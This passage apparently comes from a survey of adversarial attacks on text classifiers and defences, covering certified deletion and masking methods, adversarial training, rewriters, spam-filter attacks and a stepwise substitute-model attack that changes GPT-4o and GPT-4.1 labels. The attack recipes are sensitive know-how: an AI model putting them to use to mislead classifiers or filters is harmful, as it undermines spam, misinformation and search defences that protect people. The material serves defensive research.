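Suppose the classifier deletes each word from each copy of the text with a probability of 95%. An inserted word disappears from 95% of the copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original text. The same reasoning works in reverse if the attacker removes a word, and a replaced word also disappears from 95% of the copies. Random deletion alone therefore protects against insertions, removals and replacements.

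With a deletion rate q, a share qʳ of the copies contains none of the r edited words. For five edits and a rate of 95%, the edits may affect the other 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 of the copies. Masking with 10 of 200 words kept gives the same figure, so the wider protection does not expose more votes to the edits.

RS-Del, which was designed for malware, reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes when applied to MalConv. This means that it classified 91% of the files correctly with a guarantee that no 128 edits could change the label. Such a guarantee requires a deletion rate above 99.4% if the threshold is one half. The detector still works on the few bytes that remain, which suggests that signs of malware are spread widely through a file.

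The method also lets the defender treat a larger unit, such as a machine instruction, as one element. In a review, the unit could be a sentence, and the guarantee would cover a complete rewrite of that sentence. But if each copy kept a fifth of the sentences, the guarantee would cover changes to at most three sentences, even with a unanimous vote, and each copy of a 12-sentence review would have only two or three sentences.

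Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended random deletion to text and to more than two classes. They compared it with RanMASK, using the same underlying model for both. The deletion or masking rate was 80% for AG, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the rest. Each cell for the two methods gives accuracy and the median number of guaranteed edits:

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy without defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
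|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG, news by topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin, emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

The numbers of edits look alike, but RanMASK's cover only replacements. CERT-ED is also about three times as fast, because deletion shortens the texts.

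The emails and film reviews have the same average length and deletion rate, but very different guarantees. When 90% of the words are deleted, the guarantee can cover at most six edits, and reaching six requires about 97% of an email's copies to agree. For the median film review, only about 70% to 77% of the copies agree. A tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise spam, but often not enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

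The guarantee covers two edits, which is fewer than most attacks make on an IMDB review. TextDecepter changed four or five words on average, and TextFooler changed about thirteen. The defence still helps when an attack exceeds that limit. When TextFooler attacked IMDB reviews, accuracy was 8.0% for the unprotected model, 53.0% for RanMASK and 54.0% for CERT-ED. On SpamAssassin, CERT-ED raised accuracy from 36.2% to 95.5%.

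The attack tests favoured the defended models, however, because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed after ten minutes, and each query to a defended model meant classifying 100 copies. On SatNews, every attack with CLARE, which can insert words, ran out of time against both defences. On AG, CLARE left RanMASK with a higher accuracy than CERT-ED (77.3% against 67.9%), even though only CERT-ED offers any guarantee against insertions. But CERT-ED is faster, and the attack had made about twice as many queries to it.

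Long texts remain recognisable with a larger share of their words missing, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length instead of keeping it fixed. About the same number of words then survives in every text above average length. If the basic rate is 90% and the average text has 230 words, a 1,000-word text also keeps about 23 words, a deletion rate of 97.7%. If edits did not change the rate, a unanimous vote could survive 29 of them at 97.7%, compared with 6 at 90%. An attacker who changes the length of the text does change the rate, however, and the proof has to account for this.

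Compared with the fixed-rate methods, AdaptDel and a version tuned separately for different lengths increased the average number of guaranteed edits by more than 50% and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of about 250 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

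### Synonyms and other known edits

A defender who knows which edits to expect can leave the text readable. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, randomly replaces words with their synonyms and takes a vote over the resulting copies. Suppose "superb", "terrific" and "excellent" are listed as synonyms of one another. The classifier draws from the same three words whether a review contains "superb" or "terrific", so swapping them has no effect on the vote. If two words share only some of their synonyms, swapping them can shift some of the votes, and the proof must include that shift.

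A guarantee against synonym substitution can cover a text in which every word has changed, which guarantees based on masking or deletion can't. But it holds only for synonyms on the defender's list, and Zeng and colleagues object that attackers choose their own. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates per word, and BERT-ATTACK generates its candidates with a language model. Attackers can also use misspellings, which aren't on any synonym list.

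*Text-CRS* (2023) aims to cover a wider range of edits by certifying against changes in word order and small shifts of the word vectors. Huang and colleagues, who developed the competing method CERT-ED, say that Text-CRS covers only some of the possible insertions, deletions and replacements. They say that if its guarantee has to hold for every edit of a given size, it shrinks to zero for any text longer than two words. A defender who worries mainly about reordered words may still prefer Text-CRS.

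If attackers can only add text at the end, the "any" rule gives a much larger guarantee. The defender removes the last word, then the last two, and so on, and flags the text if any of these versions looks harmful. One of these versions is the text before the attack, so the defence catches everything the detector would have caught without the attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that deletion methods can reach very large guarantees against added endings, and that their certified accuracy depends closely on the detector's accuracy on the original texts. Each extra version the defender checks makes false alarms more likely.

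### Guarantees for search results

In a search engine, the defender wants to keep manipulated documents out of the top results. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) masks random words in each document, scores many masked copies with a ranking model, and ranks the documents by their average scores. A guarantee for the top ten means that an attacker cannot move a lower-ranked document into the top ten by changing up to a certain number of its words.

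Masking barely affected ordinary search results. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, the standard score for how high the first correct answer appears was 34.3 without masking and 34.1 with 60% of the words masked. CertDR, an earlier method that relies on synonyms, reduced the score to 31.9.

Liu and colleagues also ran four attacks that changed up to 5% of a document. Stuffing a document with words from the query to push it into the top ten succeeded 92.9% of the time against an unprotected BERT ranker. The success rate fell to 33.3% with 60% of the words masked and to 11.9% with 90% masked. For PRADA, an attack that replaces important words, the rate fell from 78.6% to 33.3% and 23.8% at the same masking levels. When an attack inserted text at the beginning, the researchers cut the same amount from the end, which turned the insertion into a replacement, the only kind of edit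 that the guarantee covers.

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of a document, but these guarantees are doubtful because the derivation counts the probability of each masking pattern twice. For a passage of average length (58 words) with 60% masked, this error understates the attacker's possible gain by a factor of about 10¹⁶, so almost any lead would count as safe.

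A rough calculation also makes the claim look implausible. If an attacker changes 17 of the 58 words and each copy keeps only 6, about 89% of the copies contain an altered word. If those copies could receive any score from 0 to 1, the tenth document would need to lead the eleventh by 0.89 to be safe. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on this proof, so it remains evidence that masking helps.

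### When the meaning lies between the parts

All of these methods lose information about how parts relate to one another. For example, the review "The critics call it a masterpiece. They are wrong." is negative, but a classifier that judges each sentence separately and returns "positive" if any sentence is positive will mislabel it, and a vote between the sentences can at best be tied. In the non-negative spam filter, one word can't cancel another, so "this is not a free offer" scores at least as high as "this is a free offer".

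Masking and deletion let the model read several words together, but rarely the ones it needs to combine. If each copy keeps 10 of 200 words, two particular words appear together in about one copy in 440, so a prediction that depends on both can hardly influence the vote. The model has to rely on clues repeated throughout the text, which works better for identifying the topic of a news item than for judging an opinion. This fits the sharp loss of accuracy on SST2. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love", which most copies lack.

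A guarantee can also preserve a wrong label. "I would recommend it" and "I would not recommend it" differ by one inserted word. If a classifier's label for the first text is guaranteed against one insertion, the classifier must give both texts the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The proofs depend only on the number of edits, not on whether a reader would still agree with the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers on text, where they call the number of edits a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. They expect the problem to be smaller for fake news, where the evidence usually runs through the whole article.

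## How much do adversarial training and larger models help?

The certified guarantees for film reviews cover fewer edits than most attacks make. Defenders who don't need a proof can instead train the classifier on attacked documents, clean up each document before classifying it, or use a larger model.

### Training on attacked documents

Adversarial training adds attacked documents to the training data with their true labels. Li and colleagues tried it against TextBugger. For example, if changing "superb" to "terrific" makes a classifier label a favourable review negative, the defender adds the edited review to the training data, labelled "positive", and retrains the classifier.

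Ideally, the training would use the most damaging version of every document. The defender would choose the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average of

max L(x̃, y; θ) over all x̃ in A(x),

where x is a training document, y is its true label, and A(x) is the set of edited versions that the defender wants to withstand. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, note that searching for the worst version at every training step takes too much computation. The usual shortcut is to attack an ordinary classifier once and add the results to the training data. Faster methods shift the word vectors instead of the words, but the shifted vectors may not match any text that an attacker could write.

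Retraining may change a classifier's weak points, so Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked the latest version of the classifier in every round. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% after further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or rose.

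The tasks included spam emails and full IMDB reviews, but the attack differed from those in earlier sections. It used the classifier's gradients to choose ten tokens and added them to the end of the text. The tokens didn't have to be readable, and the attacker didn't have to decide which sentence to edit.

Adversarial training did little against synonym substitution in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023). On single sentences from film reviews, it lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT only from 95.2% to 94.3%, and it cut accuracy on unedited sentences from 92.4% to 88.4%. Li and colleagues had reported a far larger benefit against TextBugger, perhaps because most of TextBugger's edits are misspellings of a few fixed kinds.

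### Edits missing from the training

The formula above penalises errors only on versions in A(x). A classifier that has learned to read "fo0lish" as "foolish" has not necessarily learned anything about "silly". Raina and colleagues tested this on MR film reviews by training DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on misspellings from DeepWordBug. They then attacked it with DeepWordBug and with three attacks that replace whole words:

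| Attack | Accuracy after attack, ordinary training | Accuracy after attack, trained on misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 20.1% | 37.4% |
| PWWS (dictionary synonyms) | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| TextFooler (synonyms from word vectors) | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| BAE (words proposed by BERT) | 31.4% | 34.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 17 percentage points against misspellings but by only 3 to 6 points against the other edits, so little of the protection carried over to them. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89.0% to 87.1%.

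A defender can also train on several attacks at once. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) left out one attack at a time, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. Training on several attacks could protect better against the unseen attack than training on a single one did, possibly because the unseen attack shared features with the others.

There is less evidence on whether defences against word edits also work against edits to larger units. PLAT's rewritten phrases almost always misled a BERT model defended against word replacements. *TextShield* (2023), itself a defence against word edits, reports that sentence-level attacks are harder to detect than word-level ones and that most existing defences are much less effective against them. It also reports that defences meant for every kind of edit do worse than specialised ones. Nobody appears to have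 tested the reverse, training on rewritten sentences and then attacking single words.

The protection from adversarial training also depends on where the attacker edits the text. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against strings at the end of a text, then tested them with strings inserted elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Such training may therefore fail to protect classifiers of long documents, where the decisive sentence can be anywhere.

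### Rewriting the text before classification

Gupta and colleagues put a second model, ATINTER, in front of the unmodified classifier. ATINTER is a version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They trained it to undo TextFooler's edits. If TextFooler reaches its final version of a sentence in three steps, all three versions become training inputs, each with the original sentence as the desired output. The training data also contains unedited sentences paired with themselves, so that ATINTER learns to leave ordinary text unchanged.

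The table shows success rates against BERT on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on AG news items. They are calculated from the share of correct labels that survived each attack:

| Attack | SST-2: no defence | SST-2: ATINTER | AG: no defence | AG: ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 27.0% |
| PWWS | 86.6% | 77.1% | 56.8% | 36.1% |
| TextBugger | 68.7% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 36.1% |
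| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 74.7% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| BAE | 66.1% | 65.8% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

ATINTER reduced accuracy on clean text only slightly, from 92.4% to 92.0% on SST-2 and from 94.9% to 94.7% on AG. Like adversarial training, it usually helped most against the attack used in training. On SST-2, it barely helped against BAE, and even TextFooler still overturned three quarters of the correct labels.

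Increasing the rewriter's size from 60 million to 3 billion parameters raised the average share of correct SST-2 labels that survived attack from 21.9% to 45.9%, while accuracy on clean text stayed at about 92%. The rewriter also helps with classifiers and tasks it was not trained for. The SST-2 version raised the share of correct AG labels that survived TextFooler from 18.2% to 30.8%, although clean accuracy fell by about one point. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. With the extra model, classification takes 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for one defence that retrains the classifier.

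Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack designed for the rewriter. They expect one to be difficult because an outsider never sees the rewriter's scores. But an attacker can treat the rewriter and the classifier as one system and look for edits that survive the rewriter and still fool the classifier. The texts in these tests averaged only 9 to 44 words, so the results don't show whether a rewriter can find and repair one edited sentence in a long review.

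### Six spam filters and four levels of attack

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested longer texts and a wider range of attacks, but no defences. They trained six filters on 80% of the emails in each of three collections (SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007) and used the rest for the attacks. The filters were the LSTM and the transformer discussed earlier, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network, an LSTM with an attention layer, and DistilBERT, a compact pretrained version of BERT.

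The table gives accuracy for the filters trained on Enron. For words and characters, it shows accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks, all aimed at words chosen by the LSTM's spam scores. The most damaging word attack was usually replacing words with an unknown token or deleting them, and the most damaging character attack was usually inserting random letters. The sentence column combines results for spam with a legitimate sentence added and legitimate mail with a spam sentence added. The last column shows accuracy on 1,000 new emails written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam.

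| Filter | No attack | Words | Characters | Inserted sentences | Generated emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 64.4% | 85.3% | 45.6% |
| Feed-forward | 98.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% | 68.7% | 71.0% |

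(DistilBERT's figure for inserted sentences combines its results for the two separate insertions, because the published row for both repeats the feed-forward network's numbers.)

Generated emails did the most damage, lowering the filters' average accuracy to 45%. Among the attacks that edit existing emails, inserting sentences did slightly more damage on average (69%) than changing words (72%) or characters (75%), but the order depends on the filter. Inserted sentences were the most damaging edits for the feed-forward network, the convolutional network and the transformer, while word changes were the most damaging for the other three. The LSTM did poorly on word changes partly because the attack chose its words by querying that LSTM.

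The generated emails aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody edited an original to produce them. They mainly test how filters trained on old email handle a new style of writing. Five filters did worse than chance because they got only 6% to 8% of one class right. The study's tables imply this class was the legitimate mail, but its discussion calls it spam. DistilBERT did much better, possibly because it was pretrained on a large body of text.

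The results for inserted sentences are also lopsided. Spam with an added legitimate sentence, the combination a spammer would use, got past the filters only 3% to 18% of the time. Most of the errors came from legitimate emails with an added spam sentence, which the filters flagged 16% to 85% of the time. A reader might also call some of those emails spam. Similarly, deleting the most spam-like words from a sales email can remove the sales pitch, and Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify whether an attacked email is still spam. Replacing words with synonyms, which is more likely to preserve the label, never lowered a filter's accuracy on Enron by more than five percentage points, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

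The attacks succeeded less often on TREC 2007, but they changed only 0.3% of the words there, compared with 3% in the other two collections. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that the filters trained on TREC 2007 were more robust.

### Does a larger model help by itself?

To isolate the effect of size, Howe and colleagues compared models from the same family trained on the same task. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters when used for classification, and were all trained on the same public text. On IMDB reviews, the attack with ten added tokens succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Qwen2.5, a more recent family, showed some benefit from size on IMDB and none on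 spam.

Adversarial training had a more consistent effect than model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round required so much more computation that they used more overall. Large and small models benefited about equally from adversarial training, so a large model that started out more robust stayed ahead by about the same margin.

Attackers can also use more computation. Doubling the computation for both the attack and the adversarial training favoured the attacker at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually need more computation than defence if the trend continues.

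Comparisons between different kinds of models are harder to interpret. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) compares attacks on BERT and two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, across four tasks related to misinformation. Gemma classified unedited texts somewhat better than BERT in most cases, but attacks on it were up to 27% more successful. This shows that a newer, larger model can be easier to attack, but it doesn't establish that size is the reason. The models also differ in design and pretraining, and the researchers used a different training method for Gemma, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

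The same tests show how the kind of text affects an attack. These are BERT-ATTACK's average results over four classifiers:

| Texts | Labels changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 90% | 910 |
| Threads of social media posts | 62% | 860 |
| Claims with evidence | 83% | 153 |
| Single sentences | 72% | 76 |

Long texts took more queries to attack, but length alone did not protect them. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that threads were harder to attack because they consist of many posts, each with some clue to the rumour's credibility. If so, spreading evidence over many parts of a document protects it.

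Size may also help more with some edits than with others. In *FLUKE* (2025), spelling changes to maths problems reduced performance by 10% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 2% for models with 70 and 405 billion. Added negation reduced it by 22%, 17% and 18% respectively. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that larger models coped better with unusual splits of words into tokens, with most of the gain between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither test involved a document with one decisive sentence or an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit.

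### Classifiers that make up their own labels

A general-purpose language model can classify text from a written instruction, but it may return a label that isn't among the options it was given. For example, it may return "happy" when the options are "joy", "anger" and other emotions. Other classifiers return several labels at once. An attack designed for classifiers that return one label from a fixed list may not work in either case.

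Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, get around this by training a simpler classifier to attack in its place:

1. Submit 50 texts to the target and record whatever labels it returns.
2. Turn each text and its labels into a vector, and sort the vectors into three clusters.
3. Train a substitute classifier to predict the cluster of a text.
4. For each text under attack, find the cluster farthest from it in meaning. Delete each word in turn to see which deletions most raise the substitute's confidence in that cluster.
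5. Replace those words with synonyms, in order, until the substitute changes its label or the computed similarity falls to 0.94.
6. Submit the result to the target.

The attack needs only labels and does most of its searching on the substitute. With a single query per text, it changed the label 32% to 51% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1. With five candidates per text, it did so 56% to 81% of the time. The query counts exclude the 50 texts labelled in advance.

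These rates overstate the danger because any change of label counts as a success. One of the two datasets has five grades of sentiment, so a move from "very positive" to "positive" counts. The tests also lack a comparison with random synonym swaps, which might fairly often shift a label by one grade. All the texts were tweets or single sentences from film reviews.

Wang and colleagues then tried two defences against the single-query version. One adds a warning about adversarial text to the instruction, and the other has GPT-4o paraphrase the text first:

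| Target and texts | No defence | Warning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tweets | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, tweets | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1, film reviews | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

Paraphrasing helped more than the warning in every case. Some of the remaining label changes may come from the paraphrase itself, since rewording an unedited tweet could also change its label from "joy" to "love". Newer models may respond differently.

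### How to judge a claim of robustness

A defence can look strong because it hinders the attack's search without making the classifier harder to mislead. Suppose an edit lowers a document's log odds from 5 to 4. The classifier's confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.982, so a score-based attacker can see that the edit helped. If the defender multiplies all log odds by ten, no text's label changes, but both confidences round to 1.000 and the attacker sees no difference.

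Raina and colleagues found that such rescaling raised DeBERTa's accuracy on MR reviews under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the classifier had learned nothing new. They then gave the attacker the raw scores and some labelled texts, which were enough to work out a suitable scale. The attacker searched for edits on a rescaled copy and tried them on the original classifier, and accuracy fell back to 17.8%. One published method of adversarial training had accidentally created the same false appearance of robustness by making the classifier extremely confident. That classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 56.5% to 18.4% once the attacker corrected the scale.

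A fair test must therefore adapt the attack to the defence. If the defence rescales the model's scores, a hard-label attack is a useful check because it uses only the predicted labels, which rescaling doesn't change. If the defence is a spell checker or a rewriter, the attacker should search with it in place and also try edits that the defence is known to miss.

Some gains remain after such a check. Raina and colleagues found that making the classifier's confidences much less extreme during training leads it to separate the classes more widely. After they corrected the confidence scale, this training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2%, without using examples of either attack. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell by one percentage point.

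Fair comparisons also require equal query budgets. On AG News items, TextFooler averaged 334 queries against unprotected BERT and 520 against BERT with ATINTER. Gupta and colleagues set no limit, so the attack could use the extra queries. A limit of 400 would probably have stopped many attacks on the protected classifier early and made the defence look better than it is. Even with equal budgets, a test measures robustness at only one level of attack effort. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, so a defence that holds at 100 queries may fail at 1,000.

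Finally, an edit counts only if the text keeps its true label. Przybyła and colleagues tested an attack that paraphrases the whole text, and it changed the classifier's label for 82% of news articles with about 12 queries each. But the paraphrases had an average similarity in meaning of only 0.09 out of 1, so most had probably lost the article's content. To penalise such edits, the researchers multiply three numbers for each text: 1 or 0 for whether the classifier's label changed, the similarity in meaning, and the similarity in spelling. The paraphrasing attack scored 0.00 on this measure, and BERT-ATTACK scored 0.56. The measure scores good paraphrases too low because they keep the meaning but change most of the letters, and it can't replace the human readers in the earlier studies.

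Testing a defence against hierarchical attacks also requires documents long enough to contain sentences that don't affect the classifier's decision. The tests of ATINTER, rescaled confidence and made-up labels all used short texts. The studies of spam filters, added tokens and misinformation included long documents, but their attacks either chose words directly or inserted new text. None of them tested a defence against an attacker who first looks for the decisive sentences and then edits the words in them.
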